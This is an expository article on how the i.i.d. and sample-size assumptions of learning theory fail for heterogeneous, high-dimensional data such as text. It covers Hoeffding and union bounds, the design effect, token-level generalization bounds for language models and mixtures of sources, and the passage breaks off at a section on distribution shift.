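# Heterogeneous and high-dimensional data in machine learning: when the i.i.d. assumption and sample-size requirements fail

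## What learning from examples assumes, and how text becomes data

In machine learning, programs learn to perform a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical side of the field, provides guarantees that a program that makes few mistakes on the examples it learned from will, with high probability, also make few on new ones. Most of these guarantees rest on two conditions. First, the examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that knowing one example reveals nothing about another and that all of them come from the same distribution. Second, there must be enough examples relative to the number of features, the numerical properties that describe each example.

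Much real data is heterogeneous, meaning that it mixes sources that follow different distributions. Much of it is also high-dimensional, with thousands or millions of features per example. Text is both, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) learn mostly from text. The i.i.d. assumption and the sample-size requirements therefore fail where machine learning has had its most visible success, which is a good reason to examine their purpose.

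### Examples, labels and two kinds of error

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, each example is a pair: an input and the label that the program should learn to predict. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, starts with the problem of predicting which students will pass a final exam. The input is a student's average grade on the home assignments, the label is pass or fail, and last year's students form the training set. The learner might pick a threshold grade and predict a pass for everyone above it. If the input is instead the separate grades on five assignments, each student becomes a point in a five-dimensional space, with each grade as one feature. The dimension of the data is the number of features, which differs from the parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside the model.

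A model is a rule h that turns any input into a predicted label. Comparing models requires a loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. This counts every mistake equally, which isn't always appropriate. For a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, Seldin sets the loss of a missed fire at 3,000,000 and the loss of a needless call to the fire brigade at 2,000. The owner of a different house would need different numbers.

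Two averages of the loss matter from here on:

- Training error, T(h): the average loss of h on the n training examples.
- Expected error, L(h): the average loss of h on new examples from the distribution p that produced the training set.

Users care about L(h), but they can compute only T(h) because p is unknown. The difference L(h) − T(h) is the generalization gap, and guarantees in learning theory are usually upper bounds on it.

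Language models also learn from labelled examples. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word, so any document already contains its own labels.

### What each half of "i.i.d." contributes

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states the i.i.d. assumption in two parts: every example has the same marginal distribution, and the joint probability of the sample is the product of the probabilities of the individual examples. The two parts have different consequences, which are easiest to see with a single model h chosen before looking at any data.

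If the training examples are identically distributed, each drawn from p, then the loss of h on each example has expected value L(h), and so does the training error, which is the average of these losses. This holds even when the examples depend on one another. If the examples are also independent, the variance of the average over n examples is 1/n of the variance of a single loss, because losses above and below L(h) tend to cancel.

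Seldin has an exercise that shows why independence matters. It asks for identically distributed zero-or-one variables whose average always differs from its expected value by at least one half. One answer is to flip a fair coin once and write the result down n times. Each entry has expected value ½, but the average is always 0 or 1, however large n is, because the repeated entries add no information to the first.

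In the reverse case, the examples are independent but come from different distributions. Hoeffding's inequality, the main tool in the derivation below, still applies, since its general form requires only independence and bounded losses. But the training error now settles near the average of the expected errors over the sources in the sample. If half of the examples are newspaper sentences, on which h errs 5% of the time, and half are tweets, on which it errs 25% of the time, the training error will be close to the average of 15%, which is not the error rate on either source.

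New examples must also come from p, which Seldin lists as a separate assumption. He gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy can change dramatically although both are in English. No property of the training sample can guarantee this assumption, because it concerns the model's future use. Theorists commonly make the assumption without examining it further. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) make it explicitly in *Lecture notes*, on the statistical physics of neural networks, and say that their results therefore do not cover distribution shift, a difference between the distributions of the training data and the data encountered in use.

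### Three meanings of "bias"

A systematic difference of that sort is data bias. "Bias" has several other meanings in the field, which cause a lot of confusion. Hoiem's university lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML* lists five. Three remain if we set aside errors of human reasoning and models too simple for their task.

Data bias concerns where the data came from. One of Hoiem's slides shows verb counts that Gordon and Van Durme published in 2013, taken from a large body of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "inhaled" just under a million. People seldom write that somebody inhaled, so a program that estimated how often events happen from how often they are mentioned would rate murder as more common than inhaling.

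An estimator is biased if its expected value differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. This bias comes from the calculation and can arise even on perfectly representative data. Hoiem describes it as a failure to converge to the true value even with infinite samples, but strictly that is inconsistency. A model's training error is an unbiased estimate of its expected error L(h) if the model was fixed in advance, but it is biased, normally downwards, if the model was chosen because it did well on the same data. Seldin's clearest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero whatever the expected error is.

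Social prejudice is the unjust treatment of people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits. Data bias can cause it. Hoiem describes a face recognition system, trained on predominantly white faces, that matched a Black woman to a suspect in an armed robbery and carjacking. Police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant. But a model trained on newspapers that fails on tweets suffers from data bias without treating any group unjustly, and a model trained on a representative sample of prejudiced decisions will learn the prejudice without any data bias.

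### Turning text into numbers

A review or a news story has no numerical features until someone decides how to encode it. The simplest method takes every distinct word in the collection, called the vocabulary, and describes each document with one number per word, the number of times that word occurs in it. This discards word order, so "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" get the same counts. Practitioners often rescale the counts, for instance with the common tf-idf scheme, which reduces the weight of words that occur in most documents.

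Counting sequences of words as well as single words brings back some of the order. It also multiplies the features. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word sequences and 27 trillion three-word ones. Only sequences that actually occur in the collection need a feature, but that still leaves a great many. LIBSVM, a software library for training classifiers, has a companion site with standard data sets, and several of them are text:

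| Data set | Training documents | Features | Ratio of features to documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| rcv1.binary (news stories) | 20,242 | 47,236 | 2.3 |
| E2006-tfidf (company reports, single words) | 16,087 | 150,360 | 9.3 |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court opinions) | 5,000 | 126,405 | 25 |
| news20.binary (newsgroup posts) | 19,996 | 1,355,191 | 68 |
| E2006-log1p (the same company reports, with two-word sequences) | 16,087 | 4,272,227 | 266 |

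The company reports appear twice because LIBSVM offers them in two encodings, and adding two-word sequences multiplies the number of features by 28. By contrast, the collection's HIGGS data set, from particle physics, has 11 million examples and 28 features.

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so the list can spell out any text. OpenAI's lists grew from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to 100,000 for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026). The public tokenizers that *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) compares have lists of about 100,000 to 248,000 tokens. In English, a token is roughly a short word. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured 4.7 characters per token for Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese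 company Alibaba. For four Indic languages, the same tokenizer averaged only 0.7 to 1.1 characters per token.

The size of the token list has little to do with the size of the model. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all with token lists of about 152,000 entries.

A sequence of tokens keeps the order of the text, but encoding it as numbers can take a very large number of features. The simplest encoding gives each position one feature per token in the list, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. According to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Qwen3-32B, a later model in the same series, has a list of 151,936 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 131,072 tokens. With this encoding, a full-length input would have about 20 billion features.

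In practice, the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. In Qwen3-32B the vector has 5,120 entries, about a thirtieth of the length of the token list. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors, so something the model learns about "excellent" can carry over to "superb". Word counts don't allow this, because each word is a separate feature, unrelated to the others. A full-length input still comes to 671 million numbers, and the table of embeddings adds about 778 million parameters, or 2.4% of the model. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger vocabulary compresses text better but needs a larger table, though the added parameters become negligible in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

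### How far the training error can mislead

Suppose the i.i.d. assumption holds and losses lie between 0 and 1. Take a single model h, fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the chance that the training error looks better than the truth by some margin ε:

P( L(h) − T(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Seldin's version of the proof uses independence in one step. Let Zᵢ be the loss on example i, and let λ be any positive number. The gap reaches ε exactly when the product of the n factors e^(λ(L(h) − Zᵢ)) reaches e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the product divided by e^(λnε). Because the examples are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Each of those is at most e^(λ²/8), since the loss stays between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest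 at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Without independence, the expected value of the product may not equal the product of the expected values, so the proof fails.

Call the permitted probability of failure δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) − T(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.012. A fixed model's error on 10,000 independent examples is therefore unlikely to be more than about 1.2 percentage points below its true error.

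Learning, however, means choosing among many models by their training error, which favours models that did well by luck. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye. In his extreme case, the task is to predict from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on odd or even days. There are 2n students, the training set is n random draws from them, and the learner may choose any rule. Some rule fits the training set perfectly, but the training set includes at most half of the students, and for the rest the rule is no better than guessing. Its expected error is therefore at least ¼, even though its training error is zero.

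The union bound deals with the choice. It is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Let H be the set of models that the learner chooses from and |H| their number. Allow each model a failure probability of δ/|H|, so that the total is at most δ, and put δ/|H| in place of δ in the formula for one model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

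L(h) − T(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The limit holds for all the models at once, so it holds for the one the learner picks, regardless of how it picks. The number of models affects the limit only through its logarithm. Even so, the limit can be too large to be useful. In the birthday problem, |H| is 2^(2n), and the limit is above 0.8 for any n. The union bound is also crude, because it counts two models separately even when they agree on nearly every input.

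### A running example: 10,000 product reviews

Suppose a shop has 10,000 product reviews, 50 from each of 200 writers. Together, the reviews contain 30,000 different words. Each review is labeled satisfied or not satisfied, and the shop wants a program that predicts a review's label from its word counts.

A linear classifier gives every word a weight, multiplies each weight by the word's count, adds up the results and predicts "satisfied" if the total is above zero. Let each weight take 8 bits, which allows 256 values. There are then 256^30,000 = 2^240,000 possible classifiers. At δ = 0.05:

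- ln|H| = 240,000 × 0.693 ≈ 166,355
- ln(1/δ) ≈ 3
- limit on the gap = √(166,358 / 20,000) ≈ 2.9

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that even random guessing would satisfy it. It gives no evidence about whether the classifier will do well or badly on new reviews.

Now restrict the classifier to 100 words, which it selects with the help of the same reviews. The count of possible models has to include every way of choosing 100 words out of 30,000:

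- choice of words: ln C(30,000, 100) ≈ 667
- choice of weights: 800 × 0.693 ≈ 555
- limit on the gap = √((667 + 555 + 3) / 20,000) ≈ 0.25

If this classifier errs on 10% of the training reviews, then with 95% confidence its expected error is at most about 35%. This guarantee is weak, but better than the 50% error of a coin flip. More than half of ln|H| comes from the choice of words. If the shop had fixed its 100 words before seeing any reviews, the limit would be 0.17.

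Both calculations use n = 10,000, which assumes that the reviews are independent. But fifty reviews by one person aren't independent, because they share that person's vocabulary and temperament. The effective sample size, the number of independent reviews that would carry as much information, may therefore be well below 10,000.

Text in general breaks all the conditions. Its examples depend on one another, since authors write many documents, documents copy from other documents, and each word changes the probability of the next. They also come from different distributions, because writers, sites and periods differ, and the text a model is used on may come from yet another distribution. When the features are words or sequences of words, there are usually more features than documents.

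## When examples and words depend on one another

The shop's 10,000 reviews come from 200 people, and people tend to reuse the same phrases. A customer who writes "not bad at all" as high praise will probably do so repeatedly, and a classifier that counts "bad" as a complaint will get most of those reviews wrong. The shop learns little from the fiftieth such error that it didn't learn from the first few.

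### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this, because they often interview whole households or villages at a time. The correction uses one number, the correlation ρ between the losses on two examples from the same group, which here means two reviews by the same writer. If ρ is 0, it doesn't matter who wrote a review, and if it is 1, the classifier gets either all of a writer's reviews right or all of them wrong.

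Take a classifier fixed in advance, and let σ² be the variance of its loss on a single review. The variance of the training error is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of losses, divided by n². Each of the n reviews contributes its own variance σ², plus a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 other reviews by the same writer. Reviews by different writers are independent and contribute nothing. The result is

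variance of T(h) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent reviews, the variance would be σ²/n. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, and n divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. With m = 50 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 10,000 reviews carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Even this small correlation has a large effect because each review is correlated with 49 others.

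The formula also shows which extra data would help, if ρ stays at 0.1:

| Writers | Reviews per writer | Total reviews | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 5.9 | 1,695 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10.9 | 1,835 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 100.9 | 1,982 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 5.9 | 3,390 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The effective sample size stays below 200/0.1 = 2,000 however much the same 200 people write. Copies are the limiting case, where ρ = 1, the design effect equals m, and the effective sample size is the number of originals. If someone writes down a single coin flip n times, the effective sample size is 1.

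How strongly examples are correlated depends on the quantity being estimated. One person's reviews may share much of their vocabulary while their verdicts vary independently. The same 10,000 reviews can then have a small effective sample size for estimating how common a word is, but a large one for estimating how many customers are satisfied. Error bars on a test score also need to be corrected for correlation between examples.

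### Why 1,700 cannot go into Hoeffding's bound

The design effect does not justify replacing 10,000 with 1,695 in the formulas of the previous section. For a single fixed classifier, this substitution would raise the limit on the gap from 0.012 to 0.030. But the design effect corrects a variance, while Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of extreme outcomes, and that probability depends on more than the correlation between pairs.

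As a counterexample, suppose each writer has a 10% chance of being a spammer who posts one review fifty times, while all the others write fifty independent reviews. Suppose also that the classifier is right half the time. The correlation within a writer is then exactly 0.1. The chance that all 200 writers are spammers and the classifier is right about every one of them is (0.1 × 0.5)^200, or about 10^−260. If this happens, the training error is 0 and the gap is ½. Hoeffding's formula with n = 1,695 gives an upper bound of 10^−368 on the chance of such a gap, which is false because that chance is at least about 10^−260.

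Events that rare matter here only because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the possible models. For the classifier that chooses 100 words, the bound allots each model a failure probability of about 10^−532.

The variance alone gives a weaker guarantee, Chebyshev's inequality, which Seldin presents before Hoeffding's. The probability that an average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most its variance divided by ε². For one fixed classifier at 95% confidence, this gives a valid limit of 0.054. However, it is no use for learning, because dividing the permitted failure probability among |H| models multiplies Chebyshev's limit by √|H|, whereas Hoeffding's bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm.

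The safe count for Hoeffding is the 200 writers. Averaging each writer's fifty losses gives 200 numbers between 0 and 1, whose mean is the training error. If the writers are independent, so are these averages. For one fixed classifier the limit is √(3/400) ≈ 0.087. For the 100-word classifier it is √(1,225/400) ≈ 1.75, which is vacuous, so the shop loses its guarantee of at most 35% error and would need about 9,800 writers to restore it. Counting writers is pessimistic because it allows for every writer having posted fifty copies of one review. A tighter limit requires an assumption about how one person's reviews depend on one another.

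One way to get the larger count back is to accept a narrower guarantee. If the shop only wants to predict future reviews by the same 200 people, it can treat those writers as fixed rather than as a random sample. Given who wrote them, the reviews may be close to independent, in which case all 10,000 count, but the guarantee doesn't cover new customers. Bounds for language models rely on a similar trade-off.

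### A million rows from fewer than 200 phrases

Nearly all of the data in one medical project were near-copies. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a program that reads a patient's own words in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and assesses how urgent the case is. The specification required a million examples. A generator produced them in 130 seconds by wrapping a small stock of phrases in interchangeable openings, time expressions and closing lines. A single phrase about a fever with a rash yields 446 rows, all labelled "urgent", which differ in details such as the greeting or whether the fever began this morning or last week.

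The first corpus had a million rows in four languages, built from 184 phrases. A Kinyarwanda speaker judged that no patient would talk like that, and Bayizere replaced it with 330,000 rows built from 165 phrases, or 2,000 rows per phrase. The specification set a target for the number of rows, which a computer can generate automatically, but its quality rules also required at least 3,000 phrases per language and at most 50 rows from each. A corpus built from 165 phrases fails these rules at any size. Under the 50-row cap, a million rows would need 19,835 more phrases, which Bayizere estimates would take 660 to 990 hours of clinicians' time.

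Bayizere's test set had the same defect. Its 17,942 rows came from nine sentences, and one sentence accounted for half of the rows. The model correctly recognized all 1,187 rows of routine cases, but these came from a single sentence, so the result shows only that the model handled that sentence correctly. Bayizere doesn't estimate ρ, but if it is close to 1, as it should be for rows that differ only in their wrapping, the effective sample size is at most about nine.

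One of the first corpus's two test sets never worked. Bayizere had held out whole "families" of examples, and the file describing the split correctly showed that no family or exact text occurred on both sides. Yet all 114,321 test rows used phrases that also occurred in the training set. This was leakage, meaning that information about the test data reached the model in training and could inflate its score. Another field in the same file had shown the 100% overlap from the start, but nobody had read it.

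Holding out phrases solves only part of the problem. The second corpus contains many complaints in two versions, one in the patient's voice and one in a relative's. For the fever with a rash, only 40% of the distinct words in the two versions occur in both, so the project's check for near-duplicates, which requires 85%, would not pair them. They stay on the same side of the split only because the author recorded that they express the same complaint. A collection published as a plain list of sentences lacks that information.

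It is less certain how widely the lesson applies, because, as Bayizere points out, it depends on wrappers that add no information. A generator that varied the grammar and content of a phrase would produce more than copies, and in a task like identifying authors, the wrappers themselves are evidence. For test sets, the lesson follows from the arithmetic of the design effect, but the claim that accuracy tracks the number of phrases in training is still a prediction. Bayizere designed an experiment to test it with a fixed number of rows and between 10 and 120 phrases, but the laptop restarted during the first run, so there is no result.

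### Dependence that fades with distance

Reviews fall into clearly separate groups, but in a news feed or a conversation, each item depends on the ones before it, with no clear point where the dependence stops. The dependence usually weakens as items get farther apart, and sequences in which it fades towards zero are called mixing.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, measure the speed of this fading for Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The mixing time for a tolerance ε is the smallest number of steps t after which changing the starting state changes the probability of being in any given set of states by at most ε.

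A hypothetical feed has 10,000 posts on two topics. Each post has a 90% chance of keeping the previous post's topic, and the posts depend on one another only through their topics. Each step multiplies the influence of the starting topic by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. That influence falls to 0.11 after 10 posts and first drops below 0.01 after 21, so the mixing time for a tolerance of 0.01 is 21 posts.

The method of blocks, which goes back to Sergei Bernstein in the 1920s, turns this into a guarantee. It cuts the feed into 200 blocks of 50 posts and sets every second block aside. The remaining 100 blocks are 50 posts apart, and at that distance the influence of the topic drops to about 0.00001. We can therefore treat these blocks as independent if we add about 0.001 to the probability of failure, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to their 100 averages. The same argument applies to the blocks set aside,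 and the training error is the average of the errors on the two halves. With 95% confidence, the gap for one fixed model is at most about 0.14, compared with 0.012 for 10,000 independent posts.

Longer blocks let less influence cross the gaps between them, but they leave fewer blocks to count. Blocks of 10 posts would give 500 blocks per half, but the influence crossing the gaps would add more to the failure probability than the total permitted.

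Kavian and colleagues keep the sequence whole and use a version of Hoeffding's argument for Markov chains, dividing the number of observations by a quantity computed from the mixing times. For the feed this quantity is about 28, so 10,000 posts count as roughly 360 independent ones. If the loss depends only on the topic, the variance alone would suggest about 1,100. The counts differ because the first comes from a bound on the probability of extreme outcomes, which a union bound requires, while the second reflects only the variance.

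Their paper also covers a second kind of dependence, which the learner creates. If a model uses the previous k tokens to predict the next one, changing one token can change the loss at that token and at the k that follow. One of their bounds on the gap therefore grows with k. To see whether real models behave similarly, they trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) on simple stories, with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts reduced the training loss and, over most of the range, the test loss. The training loss fell further, so the gap widened while the predictions improved, which shows that a wider gap doesn't by itself mean a worse model. On a series of hourly temperature readings, the test loss was lowest with about 32 hours of context, and the gap grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17.

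Text as a whole fits the mixing assumption poorly. A character's name on the first page of a novel can determine a word three hundred pages later. Kavian and colleagues assume that the process that produces the data has a finite memory, but nobody knows how long that memory would have to be for text.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

For a language model, the natural independent unit is the document, as the writer was for the shop, but there are too few documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier bounds that counted documents were non-vacuous only for models compressed so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text.

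In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens as data points without assuming anything about how quickly dependence fades. Their loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a probability of ½ has a loss of 1 bit. Guessing at random from a list of 32,000 tokens always gives a loss of log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits.

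The argument starts with a martingale, a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, given everything that has happened so far. It models a player's total winnings in a fair game. The player may choose each bet after looking at all earlier rounds, so the rounds can depend heavily on one another.

We can construct such a game from text. For token i, let Zᵢ be the model's expected loss minus its actual loss, where the expectation is over all possible next tokens, weighted by their true probabilities given the earlier text. Given that text, Zᵢ then has an expected value of zero, so the running sum of the Zᵢ is a martingale. This is true of any text, however its words depend on one another.

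Azuma's inequality does for martingales what Hoeffding's does for independent examples. The earlier proof needed independence only to split the expected value of a product into separate factors. Azuma's argument takes the factors one at a time, starting from the end. Whatever the text before the last token was, the expected value of the last factor is at most e^(λ²Δ²/8), where Δ is the range of the loss. That number can therefore come out of the product, and the same reasoning then applies to the factor before it, and so on back to the first. For N tokens the result has the familiar form:

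P( average of the Zᵢ ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−2Nt²/Δ²)

One remaining problem is that the loss has no upper limit. It grows without limit as the probability the model gives the true next token approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues bound the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With a 10% share and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss varies over a range of about 18 bits.

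The other problem is the choice among models. The union bound earlier gave every model the same share of the permitted failure probability. Here, models with short descriptions get larger shares. If a model fits into a compressed file of C bits, its share is about 2^−C, so that ln|H| in the old formula becomes roughly C × ln 2. (The shop's ln|H| of 1,222 was a file size in disguise, because 1,763 bits are enough to specify which 100 words the classifier uses and with what weights.) Leaving out a small cost for stating the length of the file, the bound is

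average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) )

For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each, C is 140 billion bits, and C ln 2 is 97 billion. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the last term is 18 × √(97 billion / 2.4 trillion) ≈ 3.6 bits. Random guessing has a loss of 15 bits, so a meaningful guarantee is possible. If we counted a billion documents instead of the tokens, the same term would be about 125 bits.

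Lotfi and colleagues computed their bounds for LLaMA2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. They used versions with about 2 bits per parameter:

| Model | Bound on the loss (bits per token) | Bound on the share of wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.14 | 56.2% |
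| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

A summary in the same paper gives 6.39 bits for the largest model, which seems to be the figure for its chat version. These models write fluent text, and no earlier non-vacuous bound covered models of that quality. However, the largest model predicts text best but gets the weakest guarantee, because the bound includes a penalty for model size. The bound can therefore show that a model has learned something general, but it is a bad guide to which model to use.

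### What the guarantee covers

The quantity on the left of the bound is an average over contexts in the data. If we stopped at every point in those 1.2 trillion tokens, kept the text so far, and drew a new next token, the bound would limit the model's average loss on these new tokens. It doesn't limit the loss on a new document, whose contexts were not in the training data.

The shop could make the same trade by giving up guarantees about new customers. The theorem can use such a large token count as its sample size because it no longer treats the contexts as a random sample of anything. If a single author had written all 1.2 trillion tokens, the theorem would still hold and the bound would be just as tight, but it would not measure how well the model handles anyone else's writing. Dependence between documents therefore limits what the bound covers instead of reducing the sample size.

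Lotfi and colleagues defend the quantity on two grounds. First, many different words could often come next, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by remembering which ones occurred. The formula supports this. If a model just stored the training text, compressed to 2 bits per token, its training loss would be zero, but its file would be so large that the last term would be 18 × √0.69 ≈ 15 bits, which is no better than guessing.

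Their second reason is weaker. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2 to draw the new tokens, and found correlations of 98% with accuracy and 99% with another measure of prediction quality on standard tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, and nearly anything that improves steadily with size would correlate that well over four points.

In some applications, the contexts that matter are the ones in the data. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and ask which building block to change. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of such sequences. Chatbots are different because their users mostly type things that nobody has typed before.

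### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Azuma's inequality allows for each token's loss to vary across the full 18 bits, but most losses vary far less. Finzi and colleagues derived an inequality, of the kind David Freedman proved in 1975, that uses the variation observed in the data. The main term of the resulting bound is proportional to c instead of √c, where c is the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. This is an improvement whenever c is well below 1.

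They work through a typical case in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. A model has 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a list of 50,000 tokens. Then c is about 0.1, and the allowance for the gap has four parts:

- 1.2 nats for the size of the model
- 0.03 for the variation of the loss
- 0.47 for mixing in uniform guesses
- 0.1 for the accuracy lost by rounding the parameters

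The total is about 1.8 nats per token, added to a training loss of around 2. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11. With the same inputs and a 10% share of random guessing, the Azuma version would give about 3.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Under these laws, parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so c stays constant at a fixed number of bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues tested their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, but had to leave out the largest because it no longer worked well after rounding to 4 bits. As the models grew, the two small terms in the bound fell, which are the variation of the loss and the increase in loss from rounding, but the two large terms, for size and for mixing in guesses,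 did not.

The stronger claim in the paper's title requires c itself to shrink. The argument that it does starts with a sender and a receiver who train identical copies of a model in step while the sender transmits the training text one token at a time. Each token takes as many bits as the current model's loss on it, so the whole text takes the sum of the losses during training. If both already had the finished model, the same text would take the sum of that model's losses. The difference is approximately an upper limit on the information that the model gained from the text, whatever its parameter count. For Pythia, this difference grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the parameters. Information per token therefore falls with scale, and so does the bound.

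At the sizes tested, this second method gives weaker bounds than counting parameters. Finzi and colleagues expect it to overtake parameter counting somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The claim that the gap shrinks rests on a theorem and an extrapolated curve, and they say they can't explain why the training curves have the shape they do. Their bound also covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data.

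### More documents or longer ones

Assumptions about how text is generated make it possible to prove results about new documents. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume that two influences determine the next token. The first is a set of regularities that all documents share. For example, "nice" follows "the weather was" more often than "cat" does. The second is a hidden context, such as an evening with friends in a bar, drawn afresh for each document. Tokens within a document depend on one another, but the documents are independent.

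For n documents of T tokens each and a list of W tokens, they prove that the expected excess loss of a suitably sized transformer on a new document is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

W/n + n^(−a) + T^(−b) + W^(−c)

Here a, b and c are positive exponents, and they are smaller when the functions being learned are rougher or take more inputs. The first term is the error from learning an embedding for every token. With 100,000 tokens and a billion documents, it is 0.0001 before constants. The second is the error from learning the shared regularities, and only more documents reduce it. The third is the error from inferring the current document's hidden context, and only a longer document reduces it. In a simple case of the theorem, with three-dimensional embeddings and a context that acts through the last two tokens, b is 1/3, so a document eight times as long halves this part of the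 error. The last term arises because tokens are discrete, and it is usually small.

In this model, how useful a token is depends on what one wants to learn. The ten-thousandth token of a document still helps a reader understand that document, but under the theorem it does not count as evidence about language in general. That may be a weakness of the proof. Kong and colleagues train their model only on the last token of each document, whereas real language models train on all of them. They also assume that no token's probability is extremely small, which is not true of real text. They leave open whether longer documents could also speed up the learning of what all documents share.

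## When the data come from many different sources

Kong and colleagues assume that all documents share one set of regularities. Large collections rarely fit that assumption, and statisticians describe them as mixtures of sources. Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, write the distribution of a label y, given an input x, in a form that simplifies to

λ₁p₁(y | x) + λ₂p₂(y | x) + … + λₖpₖ(y | x)

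Here λⱼ is the share of the population that belongs to source j, and pⱼ describes how labels depend on inputs in that source.

### Small groups in large samples

A sample of n examples contains about nλⱼ from source j. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's customers are professional cooks, who judge knives by their own standards. About 50 of every 10,000 reviews would then come from cooks, and if each customer writes 50 reviews, one cook may have written them all. Ten million reviews would include about 50,000 from 1,000 cooks, which is enough to learn what cooks want. Fan and colleagues consider this the main advantage of very large data sets. Groups that analysts of small samples dismiss as outliers, such as patients with a rare disease, become large enough to study.

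However, this only helps someone who models the groups separately. The usual method pools all the examples and picks the model with the lowest average loss. As n grows, that average approaches λ₁L₁(h) + λ₂L₂(h) + …, where Lⱼ(h) is the expected error of model h on source j. This limit depends on each source's share of the data, λⱼ, but not on n. If one source supplies 95% of the data and another 5%, lowering the error on the large source by 1 percentage point reduces the average as much as lowering it on the small one by 19. Pooled training therefore tends to neglect minority groups, as *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Liu and Cui, 2025) warns.

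An example adapted from *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a model can do on a small group. The model predicts whether a reviewer is satisfied, using only the number of exclamation marks per hundred words. Reserved writers use between 0 and 2, spread evenly, and are satisfied when they use more than 1. Effusive writers use between 4 and 6, and are satisfied when they use more than 5. The model can set only one threshold. If 95% of reviews come from reserved writers, the best threshold is 1. All effusive writers are above it, so the model predicts that every one of them is satisfied and is wrong for half of them. Its average error is still only 2.5%, and more reviews would not move the threshold. A model with several thresholds could serve both groups, because their ranges don't overlap.

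Sometimes nobody has recorded which group an example belongs to. Liu and Cui describe a method that searches for the division of the data that most improves prediction. In one test, which involved predicting crop yields from weather and location, the method found two groups that closely matched the regions growing wheat and rice, although the data did not include the crop.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

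The shares of the sources often change between training and use, and sources can also change internally. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use a standard division into three kinds of shift:

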